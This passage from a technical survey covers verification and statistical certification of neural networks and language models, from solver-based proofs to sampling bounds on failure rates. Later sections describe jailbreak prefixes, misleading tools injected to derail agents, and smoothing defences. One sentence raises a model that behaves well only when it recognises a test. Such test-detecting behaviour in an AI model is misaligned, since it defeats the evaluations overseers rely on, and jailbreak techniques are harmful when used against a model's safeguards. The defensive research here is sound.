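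Solvers of this kind can handle thousands of neurons. Yang, Tan and colleagues added proofs that an independent program can check. Of the 960 robustness queries in their benchmark, 835 had counterexamples. Their solver proved the other 125 properties within 500 seconds each, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs. A leading general SAT solver managed 77. While developing the checker, they found an error in their solver that had led it to false conclusions.

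Most quantised networks store numbers in 8 or 4 bits instead of one, which preserves accuracy better but makes exact verification harder. Bit-vector solvers represent each number as a row of bits and each addition or multiplication as a circuit on those bits, so one neuron needs a large formula instead of a single count. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) reports that early attempts with solvers for logic and arithmetic struggled beyond toy examples. It also notes that verification results can differ greatly between a quantised network and the exact one, so a proof for one may not hold for the other.

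*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) presents three encodings that made robustness checks several orders of magnitude faster, but it concludes that describing a whole network in one formula limits this approach.

### What stands in the way for language models

None of the networks in these experiments was a language model. Yang, Tan and colleagues name binarised language models as a future goal, but the 32-layer model used as an example earlier computes 320 million ReLUs for a 1,000-token text, while the solvers for binarised networks handle thousands of neurons. Language models described as binary also often restrict only the weights to binary values and keep more bits for the numbers that pass between layers, so their neurons compute more than a count.

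Attention is the main obstacle for Lipschitz networks. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. Suppose, for example, that each position holds one number, which serves as its query, key and value. The current position holds 0 and two others hold 10 and −10. All scores are then 0, so the output is the plain average, 0. If the current number changes to 0.1, the scores become 0.01, 1 and −1, and the output becomes 5.8, a change 58 times as large as the change in the input. With 100 and −100 in the other positions, changing the current number from 0 to 0.01 changes the output by 57.5, which is 5,750 times as much. Larger numbers in those two positions increase the ratio without limit.

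A constant does exist if the vectors have limited size, which the rescaling between layers in real models tends to ensure. But according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), known bounds on it grow with both the size of the vectors and the length of the text. The constants also multiply across layers, so even a constant of 3 per layer gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ after 32 layers. That would reduce the radius for a margin of 0.5 to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

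Changing the attention mechanism can remove this problem. One variant computes scores from distances between vectors instead of products. *LipsFormer* (2023) notes that this variant has a Lipschitz constant only if queries and keys use the same matrix, which makes the model perform worse. LipsFormer itself, a transformer for images, compares only the directions of queries and keys, and scales down what each block adds to its input. With N blocks, each with a constant of at most κ and a scaling factor of 1/N, the whole network has a constant of at most (1 + κ/N)^N, which never exceeds e^κ. For 32 blocks and κ = 5, this is about 104. A margin of 0.5 would give a radius of 0.0034, about a hundredth of the radius for a constant of 1.

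LipNeXt avoids attention because its designers found no straightforward way to control attention's Lipschitz constant. Its shifts move information by one position per block, so after 32 blocks a position can receive information from at most 32 positions away in each direction. That may be enough for small images, but a word in a long text can depend on another word thousands of tokens earlier.

Even if a language model had a small Lipschitz constant, it would be unclear which property to prove. Text has no natural equivalent of a small change, and a small region around a word's vector may contain no other word, as with the text classifiers in the previous section. Certified training could use a larger region that includes other words, but some of those words should change the answer. "Is 7 a prime number?" and "Is 8 a prime number?" differ by one token, and a model that is provably robust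 to that change must answer one of them incorrectly.

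## Can a shorter description of the model be verified in its place?

Researchers have verified short descriptions of small transformers and of one small part of a model the size of GPT-2. To extend such a proof to the original network, they must also bound how far the network can differ from its description.

Suppose a solver proves that a program always scores the correct answer at least 1 higher than any other answer. If each of the network's scores is always within 0.4 of the program's, the network scores the correct answer at least 0.2 higher than any other, so it is also proved correct. If the scores can differ by 0.6, the proof no longer guarantees that the network is correct. Bounding the difference between the network's scores and the program's is itself a verification problem about the network, so a shorter description helps only if this difference is easier to bound than the network's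 own behaviour.

### Programs that count

A C-RASP program is a list of rules. At each position in a text, every rule has a value, which is either a whole number or true or false. The operator # counts the positions so far, including the current one, at which a condition is true. The following program accepts texts with balanced brackets:

opened = #"("
closed = #")"
violation = opened < closed
balanced = (#violation = 0) and (opened = closed)

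The program accepts a text if the last rule is true at the last position. On the text "())(", the rules have these values:

| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| closed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| violation | false | false | true | false |
| #violation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| balanced | false | true | false | false |

The text has two brackets of each kind, but the program rejects it because a bracket closed before it had opened.

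C-RASP programs describe exactly the sets of texts that softmax transformers can recognise if their precision is fixed outside attention and logarithmic inside. Yang and colleagues base their undecidability proof for these transformers, mentioned earlier, on programs whose accepted texts encode solutions of polynomial equations. The equation x + y = z becomes the condition #x + #y = #z, but multiplication takes more work, because a program can add counts and not multiply them. Their text for 2 × 3 = 6, with spaces added here, is:

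xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

It has two x's, three y's and six z's. The program must check that every block has as many z's as there are x's, but it can't restart a count at the beginning of a block, so the capital letters cancel the small ones. At every y, #z − #Z must equal #x, and at every Y, #z must equal #Z. Further rules fix the order of the letters. The text for a system of equations joins one such piece per equation, and the program requires each unknown to have the same count in every piece.

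### Checking a program for texts of every length

Undecidability means only that no tool succeeds on every program. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presents the first automatic method for verifying C-RASP programs. The method translates each program into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems, and checks the result with Kind 2, an existing verifier for Lustre.

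A Lustre variable is an infinite stream of values, and the operator "pre" gives its previous value. The count of violations becomes:

n = if violation then 1 else 0
c = n -> pre(c) + n

The arrow separates the value at the first position from the formula for all later ones. Because a stream never ends, the translation adds an end marker after the finite text and then repeats a filler symbol forever. Kind 2 checks a condition at the end marker, such as whether program B accepts every text that program A accepts, whether two programs accept the same texts, or whether a program accepts every text. If the condition fails, Kind 2 returns a text as a counterexample.

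Induction can prove a claim for every length at once with two checks, one for the first position and one for a general step. For example, take the claim that every balanced text has an even number of symbols. At position 1, opened + closed is 1. Each further symbol adds 1 to both this sum and the position number, so the two are always equal. Wherever opened = closed, the position number is therefore twice the number opened, which is even.

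Jiang and colleagues combine Kind 2 with a search that makes small random changes to a program to fit it to 1,000 labelled texts of up to 100 symbols. Each time Kind 2 finds a counterexample, they add it to the labelled texts and search again. They tried two tasks on 18 sets of texts:

| Task | Solved | Search time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a smaller program equivalent to a given one | 15 of 18 | 1–154 s | 10–91 s |
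| Fit the labelled texts without accepting anything a given program rejects | 11 of 18 | 10–279 s | 6–48 s |

Jiang and colleagues report that search and verification together take at most 300 seconds, but 300 seconds was also the time limit, so that figure excludes the failures. Both tasks failed for brackets nested at most three deep and at most twelve deep, and the second task also failed for balanced brackets of any depth.

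For balanced brackets, search alone found a program that labelled 99.5% of held-out texts correctly. When Kind 2 supplied counterexamples, the search found a provably exact program after 21 rounds.

These proofs depend on the given program being right. Jiang and colleagues define one benchmark, Majority, as the texts with at least as many a's as b's, but the program they print for it accepts texts with at least as many b's as a's. The mismatch may be only a misprint, but Kind 2 could not have detected it, because Kind 2 compares programs with each other, not with a description in words.

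### A fragment that is always decidable

In the positive fragment of C-RASP, a program may add counts and compare the sum with a constant, but may not subtract one count from another. It can check that a text has at least five a's, but not that it has equal numbers of a's and b's. Yang and colleagues prove that this fragment matches the fixed-precision softmax transformers with a strict future mask discussed earlier. As with those transformers, the shortest accepted text can be exponentially long in the size of the program, but no longer. For example, the short program "#a = 1,000,000" accepts only one text over the single letter a, and that text has a million symbols.

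That text is long but easy to describe, as "a, a million times". Zetzsche and colleagues prove that if a program in the fragment accepts any text, it accepts one with a short description of this kind. Sums without subtraction never decrease, so each comparison with a constant can change between true and false at most twice. The text therefore splits into a small number of phases, each of which can be filled with repeated pieces. The short description serves as a certificate, and deciding whether a program in the fragment accepts any text is NP-complete.

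This does not yet show that satisfiability for the transformers themselves is in NP, because Yang and colleagues' translation can produce a program exponentially longer than the transformer. They leave open whether a polynomial-length translation exists. If one exists and can be computed in polynomial time, satisfiability for these transformers is in NP, well below the NEXP bound given earlier.

A limit on text length also helps. Zetzsche and colleagues show how to convert any C-RASP program into the positive fragment in polynomial time if the limit is written in unary.

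### From a trained transformer to a program

Jiang and colleagues did not extract any of the programs they verified from a trained transformer. They also trained transformers on many of the same tasks, one of which is to recognise ab, abab, ababab and so on. The verified program labels texts of every length correctly for this task. The transformer labelled 98.1% of texts correctly up to length 50 and 90.9% at lengths from 101 to 150, so a proof that the program makes no errors would not hold for the transformer.

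The published translations from transformers to C-RASP start from idealised models, but Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start from small trained ones in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They first rewrite the whole transformer as a program in the RASP family, to which C-RASP belongs. They then use causal interventions, which change parts of a computation and measure the effect, to find a small part of the program that is sufficient for the task. They often recovered simple programs from transformers that also worked on texts longer than those in their training data. Interventions on examples are evidence that the small program matches the transformer, but they don't prove that it does so for every text.

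Proving that a shorter program matches the transformer is, in general, no easier than verifying the transformer directly. For example, if the program accepts no inputs, proving that they match means proving that the transformer accepts no inputs.

### Using an explanation to shorten the proof

One can also prove properties of the trained network itself and use the description only to shorten the proof. The description then comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithm a network's weights carry out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses such a description to prove lower bounds on a transformer's accuracy over all possible inputs.

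Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one attention layer with one head, a width of 32 and no feed-forward network. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

The model finds the largest of four numbers by giving larger numbers more attention. A number's attention score depends almost only on the number itself and rises by about 1.24 per unit. Since e^1.24 is about 3.4, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention weight as a number one smaller. Even if the other three numbers are all one less than the largest, the largest gets 53% of the weight. The head then copies the numbers it attends to into the output scores, so the largest number usually scores highest.

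A brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, without using this explanation. It gives the exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with input length.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. For a given largest number and last number, if the network answers correctly when the other positions all hold one number, and also when they all hold another, it answers correctly when they hold a mixture of the two. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues call it cubic because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Its accuracy bound is below the true accuracy because it counts an input as wrong whenever any of the related checks fails.

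A proof can be even shorter if it doesn't check every combination of three numbers. It instead bounds parts of the computation separately and adds up the worst cases, which makes the bound loose for the same reason as in interval arithmetic. The explanation shows where this looseness matters. Suppose one term is 0 when y = 1 and 10 when y = 2. A second term is 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2, plus or minus 1 depending on z. The sum is never below 9, but adding the separate minimums, 0 and −1, gives a bound of only −1. If the proof first moves the second term's average over z into the first term, the minimums become 10 and −1, and the bound is 9. In the actual proofs, this step doubled the accuracy bound.

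The next table gives averages over the 151 models. The last column estimates how many free parameters the explanation leaves open.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without moving averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
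| Sub-cubic, cheapest treatment of attention scores | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The cubic proof offers the best trade-off here, because it takes about four million times less work than brute force and loses less than five points. The sub-cubic proofs reduce the work by only another factor of 16, but that factor grows with the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens instead of 64 numbers, the cube of the vocabulary size is 50,000 times its square.

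More accurate explanations tended to give tighter bounds. Some of the proofs approximate the attention scores by a pattern that depends on a single property of each number. Gross and colleagues obtained higher bounds for models that followed this pattern more closely, but how closely they followed it explained at most 41% of the variation between models.

### Why small unexplained errors become a large problem

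These theorems cover the trained networks themselves. The proof assumes worst-case values for anything the explanation leaves out, so a wrong explanation leads to a weak bound, not a false one. No separate proof has to connect the explanation to the network.

This approach is safe, but the leftover errors multiply. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues found that a simple pattern approximates the product well. But when they approximated each matrix separately, to avoid the work of multiplying them, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became useless.

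When matrices are multiplied, the worst-case error can be far larger than the typical error. If the width is 32, each entry of a matrix product is a sum of 32 terms. If the errors in these terms have random signs, they largely cancel, and their sum is typically √32, or about 5.7, times as large as one error. If they all have the same sign, the sum is 32 times as large, which is about 5.7 times the typical case. Multiplying four matrices takes three multiplications, so the worst case is roughly 5.7³, or about 180, times the typical one. At a width of 4,000, the factor would be about 250,000, and the dozens of layers in a language model would increase it further.

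If we knew why the errors cancel, a proof could use a smaller bound. Gross and colleagues suspect that the cancellation often has no short explanation, because the errors behave like noise. They suggest estimating the typical error instead of the worst one, but the result would no longer be a guarantee.

Follow-up work has moved to somewhat harder tasks. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have obtained informative bounds for transformers trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) and on more general group operations. More detailed explanations again gave better bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses compact proofs to grade explanations by the tightness of the bound and the length of the proof.

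All these proofs rely on people to analyse each model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* explores a more automatic approach using crosscoders, auxiliary models that rewrite a network's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a large set. A general procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof would apply to any model that has a crosscoder. Nobody has yet built a complete proof this way.

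### Circuits that a solver can check

A circuit is a part of a network that performs one task when all other connections are set to zero. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, a single-author preprint, uses exact arithmetic and solvers to check four properties of circuits:

- **Equivalence:** on every prompt in a fixed list, the circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program.
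- **Invariance:** changes to a prompt that should not matter do not change the choice.
- **Necessity:** removing any one connection changes the choice on at least one prompt.
- **Robustness:** the choice stays the same if every entry of the last internal vector changes by up to 0.01.

One task is to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark, whichever opened it, and another is to choose between two kinds of closing bracket. Somani first verified all four properties for circuits with three and six connections in a model with about 8,000 parameters, on 128 inputs per task. After the model was retrained, however, the verifier could not decide robustness for half of the inputs because of the step that rescales vectors between layers. Training the model without this step solved the problem.

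The larger experiment used a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with 12 layers and 144 attention heads. To make it easier to verify, Somani replaced softmax with sparsemax, used an activation function made of two linear pieces, and removed the rescaling. Somani emphasises that removing the rescaling raised the model's loss by only 0.0087. Compared with an ordinary GPT-2 trained the same way, all the changes together raised the loss by 0.0716, from 3.1340 to 3.2056.

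A search for small exact circuits in this model failed. The best quotation circuit had 17 connections and was wrong on one of 512 new prompts. A bracket circuit was right on all 512, but only because it kept all 144 heads. The two tasks are almost the same, so the difference seems to come from how the model spreads each task over its parts.

Somani therefore built a circuit instead of finding one. Somani replaced the attention scores of two heads with a short program that determines where they attend from the tokens and their positions alone, then trained only these heads' value and output weights, with the rest of the model frozen. The final circuit has three connections, which link the input to the output through one feed-forward network and one of the program heads.

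The circuit passed all four checks on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. With a fixed prompt, the program determines where the head attends, so only ordinary arithmetic remains and the solver has nothing to search. Robustness is also easy to compute, because the two output scores are linear in the last vector. The largest safe change is the winning token's lead divided by the sum of the absolute differences between the two tokens' output weights. A lead of 0.3 and a sum of 20 would give 0.015, which is close to the smallest value in the experiment.

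### How much of the model the circuit proof covers

The proof covers only the circuit, but the model's other connections stay active in normal use. With both program heads removed, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it has another way to do the task. The complete modified model chose correctly on all 1,280, but Somani measured this and did not prove it. The proof also compares only the two quotation marks, so the complete model could still prefer some other token to both. The solver found a short input, outside the list of prompts, on which the circuit fails.

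Somani also tried describing a circuit without changing it, by training a small ReLU network to imitate the circuit and using the solver to compare a short program with the imitation. In the quotation task, the program matched every example in the data, but the solver found a three-symbol input, `!"!`, for which the imitation produced a single quotation mark and the program a double one. A proof that the program and the imitation agree applies to the original circuit only if the imitation matches the circuit on every input in the domain.

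One could easily prove the complete model's choices on a list of 1,280 prompts without a circuit, by running the model on each prompt with guaranteed limits on the rounding errors. Somani acknowledges that checking every input is enough to compare choices on a finite list. A circuit could save work when there are too many inputs to list, but a proof would then have to bound the effect of every omitted connection on all of those inputs, through all 12 layers.

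## What can sampling guarantee when a proof is out of reach?

Sampling can guarantee that a model rarely fails, but not that it never does. If a developer runs a model on a million random prompts and sees no failure, the failure rate on prompts of that kind is at most about three in a million, with 95% confidence. This works for models of any size, because the developer only has to run the model and check its outputs.

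### From "never" to "rarely"

Earlier sections made claims of the form "no input in the set X fails". Sampling replaces the set with a probability distribution, and the claim becomes "with 95% confidence, an input drawn from this distribution fails with probability at most p". Language models usually pick their tokens at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on another, and p can account for this randomness too.

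Suppose the true failure rate is p and the developer draws n prompts independently. Each passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is larger than 1 − 0.05^(1/n), this probability is below 5%. A developer who sees no failures can therefore claim

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

and, whatever the true rate is, this method leads to a false claim at most 5% of the time. For large n the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

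| Samples without a failure | Bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

This derivation doesn't use the structure of the network, so the same n gives the same bound even for transformers, whose verification may take doubly exponential time or be undecidable. For sampling, the network's size affects only how much computation each run takes. For the eight-billion-weight model in the earlier example, a million runs on 1,000-token texts take about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Hardware that would need a month to compute linear bounds around a single text could do this in about four and a half hours. Three billion runs would take about a year and a half.

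The Clopper–Pearson method extends the calculation to cases where some samples fail. Its upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing so few failures is only 5%. One failure in a million samples gives a bound of 4.7 in a million. The two-sided version also gives a lower bound and allows 2.5% for each side, so its upper bound with no failures in n samples is about 3.7/n.

The more familiar error bars based on the normal distribution do not work here, because with no failures they have zero width, as if the failure rate were known to be exactly zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports a simulation with 100 data points in which nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

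### What counts as a sample and as a failure

The samples must be independent. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that 1,000 steps by an AI agent in one task do not count as 1,000 samples, because each step depends on the earlier ones. A tester can instead count each complete run as one sample. The paper also notes that developers have to estimate the probabilities again after updating the model.

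Someone or something must also judge whether each output is a failure, and with a million outputs the judge is usually another model. If it catches only half of all failures, a million outputs with none flagged support an upper bound of six in a million on the failure rate, instead of three. To calculate that bound, the tester has to know what share of failures the judge misses. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) offers a statistical method for testing with imperfect judges, but its guarantees are relative to a set of examples labelled by people, including any biases in those labels.

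### Guarantees for a distribution of prompts

In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (2025), Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues applied Clopper–Pearson bounds to language models. They turned each of 250 unfinished sentences about professions into a pair of prompts that differ only in the person's gender. For each pair, they drew 50 random prefixes, put each in front of both prompts, and used a program to check the answers for bias.

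There were three kinds of prefix. The first is a string of random tokens. The second mixes instructions from known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and changes some tokens at random. The third adds noise to a jailbreak's internal vectors, which requires access to the model's weights. The table shows the average lower and upper bounds on the probability that a pair of answers is unbiased. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

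| Model | Random tokens | Mixed jailbreaks | Jailbreak with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.93–1.00 | 0.92–1.00 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.92–1.00 | 0.80–0.96 | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.92–1.00 | 0.60–0.83 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.92–1.00 | 0.44–0.67 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92–1.00 | 0.22–0.42 | 0.30–0.52 |

With 50 samples, the best possible lower bound is 0.025^(1/50), or about 0.93, so the top entries mean that the program found almost no bias, but they don't rule out bias in 7% of cases. The program agreed with human judgements in only 76% of cases, and the bounds don't account for its errors.

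The table shows how much a guarantee depends on the distribution. Mistral 7B looks as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with random prefixes but far worse with jailbreaks.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) extend the method to conversations with several turns in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*. They generate the conversations by moving through a graph of related queries and bound the probability of a catastrophic answer. *Lumos* (2025) provides a programming language for describing prompt distributions as graphs and drawing independent samples from them.

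Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, tested agents that choose software tools from a registry that anyone can add to. A search program shortlists 10 of about 300 tools, and a language model picks one. In each of ten rounds, another language model adds five misleading tools, designed after seeing the agent's previous choice. A trial counts as correct only if the agent chooses a suitable tool in every round. After 1,000 trials with Llama 3.1 8B, the upper bound on the probability of a correct trial was about 0.20 for the most effective kinds of misleading tool.

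That figure may make the agent's individual choices seem less reliable than they are. If the rounds were independent, an agent that chose correctly 85% of the time would complete ten rounds without a mistake in 20% of trials. An upper bound on how often a system behaves correctly can show only that the system is unreliable, so a developer who wants to show that it is reliable needs a lower bound.

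### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can show whether an attacker could change the answer to a particular input by altering it slightly, which can't be determined from a failure rate. The method adds random noise to the input many times, runs a classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen et al., 2019) gave the method its standard form.

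Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the most common answer A has probability p_A, and the runner-up B has probability p_B. The vote then stays the same for every input within a Euclidean distance of

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

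The formula holds because moving the input by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations, and the new cloud overlaps the old one. In the worst case, the copies labelled A all lie on the side the cloud is leaving. The probability of A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and that of B rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). In the example, after a move of 0.5, A's probability is still at least 0.91 and B's is at most 0.09. At a distance of 1.16, both bounds reach 0.5.

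Nobody knows p_A exactly, so it has to be estimated by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies of the input are all classified as A, the zero-failure bound gives p_A ≥ 0.997 with 95% confidence, and the radius is 1.37. A million copies, all classified as A, would raise the radius only to 2.26. The 95% confidence applies to the bound on p_A. If that bound is correct, the guarantee covers every input within the radius, including any an attacker chooses.

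However, the guarantee applies to the vote and not to the original classifier, which may still give a wrong answer on a nearby input. A developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the vote, which takes many runs per answer. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of Chaudhary and colleagues' paper, rejects smoothing for language models for both reasons. The classifier must also stay accurate on noisy inputs. More noise increases the radius if p_A stays the same, but it usually lowers p_A. Lipschitz networks avoid the repeated runs and the statistical uncertainty, but only because their designers restrict every layer.

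### Smoothing text

Gaussian noise doesn't suit text because tokens are discrete, so researchers hide or delete random tokens instead. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) hides tokens by preventing later positions from attending to them. Replacing the tokens with a mask symbol would work less well, because the models weren't trained with one.

A simple count shows what hiding tokens can guarantee. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, each copy shows a random 20 of them, and an attacker changes three. The probability that a copy shows none of the three is

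(80 × 79 × 78)/(100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.508

On those copies the model behaves the same as before the attack, so the attack can lower p_A by at most 0.492. The majority answer is therefore safe if p_A was above 0.992. With four changed tokens, this argument gives no guarantee. Showing only 5 of the 100 tokens would allow up to 12 changes, but few prompts remain understandable with 95% of their tokens hidden. The method in the 2026 paper treats tokens that carry the prompt's structure separately, since hiding them can make the model's output collapse. If a method always shows certain tokens, the guarantee does not cover changes to them.

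Many jailbreaks add text instead of changing it. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes tokens at random, at an adaptable rate. If a method deletes each token with probability 0.9, it removes all six tokens added by an attacker with probability 0.9⁶, or 0.53, leaving a randomly shortened copy of the original prompt. If the model gives the same answer on 99% of such copies (p_A = 0.99), that answer is guaranteed to keep its majority after six added tokens, but not after seven. Protecting against 20 added tokens would require deleting almost 97% of the prompt.

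SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the jailbreak succeeded. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives its formal guarantee. If each changed copy defeats the attack with probability 0.8, at least five of ten copies do so with probability 0.994. But the 0.8 depends on how many changed characters it takes to break the attack, which is an assumption about the model and the attack.

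### Probabilities too small to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton asked whether one can estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion without running the model billions of times. They estimated the probability that a random prompt makes a model rank a particular token highest. To check the estimates, they ran small transformers on 2³² prompts (about 4.3 billion) from each of eight distributions.

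One approach is importance sampling, which samples from a different distribution in which the rare event is common and corrects for the difference. Suppose the event occurs in 20% of the altered samples, and each of those samples is 2,000 times less likely under the original distribution. The estimated probability is then 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. Another approach, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each internal vector into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines the first part of each vector with the remainder of every vector, producing n² artificial vectors from n real ones.

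In Wu and Hilton's error tables, the best importance-sampling method had a lower average error than quadratic logit decomposition. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that these errors were calculated after adjusting the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. They tested the methods without this adjustment on models with one, two and four layers, using 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no prompt that triggered them. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but usually overestimated, because it treats the two parts of its decomposition as independent.

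Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ can be reached in eight stages, each with a probability of 10%. At each stage, the method keeps the internal vectors that come closest to producing the target token, copies them and moves the copies slightly at random. Its estimates had less bias than those from quadratic logit decomposition but varied more from token to token. It did better when the evaluation treated errors in both directions alike, but worse when underestimates counted much more. The method relies on a fitted model of which internal vectors are typical, and errors in that model can produce severe underestimates.

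Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to complete answers from larger models. They first sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
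| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. A judge that flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never failed.

To reduce the number of samples, Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal state. They sample from this version and reweight the answers. The method matched brute-force estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. But if the unsafe version almost never produces some kind of harmful answer that the original can give, the estimate will usually be too low, with no sign of the error.

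Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that none of these estimates is a guarantee. They compute a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Their program searches the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and multiplies the token probabilities along each path to get that answer's exact probability. The sum for the harmful answers it finds can't exceed the true probability of harm.

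The search proved that, at one setting, Llama 3.2 3B had a probability of at least 1.3 in a million of giving a harmful answer to a question about robbing a bank. Ordinary sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answer and gave a range from 0 to 10%. So the true probability could be anywhere between about one in a million and one in ten. An upper bound that holds with certainty would be much harder to get than a lower bound, because the search would have to find harmless answers that together make up nearly all the probability, rather than just a few harmful ones.

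In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from small tests to large deployments. They estimate the probability p of a bad answer to each test prompt and fit a curve to the ten highest values. On this curve, −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of e⁻⁸, or 0.03%, and the worst of 1,000 has e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, the forecast for 10,000 is e⁻², or 14%. When they used 900 prompts to forecast misuse risks for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

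### When the inputs come from somewhere else

These failure rates and forecasts depend on the prompts in use resembling the prompts in the test, but attackers choose prompts that cause failures. If a distribution covers 10¹⁵ equally likely prompts, a failure rate of three in a million still allows three billion of them to fail, and an attacker needs to find only one to cause failures repeatedly.

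An estimate from sampling can also be wrong for ordinary users if their requests differ from those in the test. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewordings of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

A bound weakens but still applies if the distribution of prompts changes by a limited amount. If no prompt is more than 100 times as likely in use as it was in the test, the failure rate is at most 100 times as high, so a bound of three in a million becomes 300 in a million. This covers moderate changes in what people ask, but not an attacker who repeats one prompt that the test distribution almost never produces.

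One reply is to include attacks in the test. Chaudhary and colleagues do this with their jailbreak prefixes, but acknowledge that their guarantees cover average behaviour under those prefixes, not the worst case. Yeon and colleagues let the misleading tools adapt to the agent's choices, and *How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes a similar approach for conversations, with a sampler that steers towards a harmful answer. These tests are closer to a real attack, and a low score is strong evidence of a problem, but a high score is weaker evidence of safety because a better attacker might do something the sampler never tries.

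Smoothing covers every attack within its radius, but for text that radius is a few changed or added tokens, while a jailbreak may rewrite the whole prompt.

Developers can also draw their samples from real use. Jones and colleagues suggest that data from a beta test can partly correct for differences between test and deployment, but not for changes over time. A developer who keeps sampling real conversations after release can update the bound as users change, but a new kind of failure will occur in use before the estimate reflects it.

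Testing on real conversations also helps with a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The zero-failure bound still holds for such a model if the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use. If the model can tell the two apart, the distributions differ, and the bound applies only to the test distribution.

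## What does a proof about the network leave unproven?

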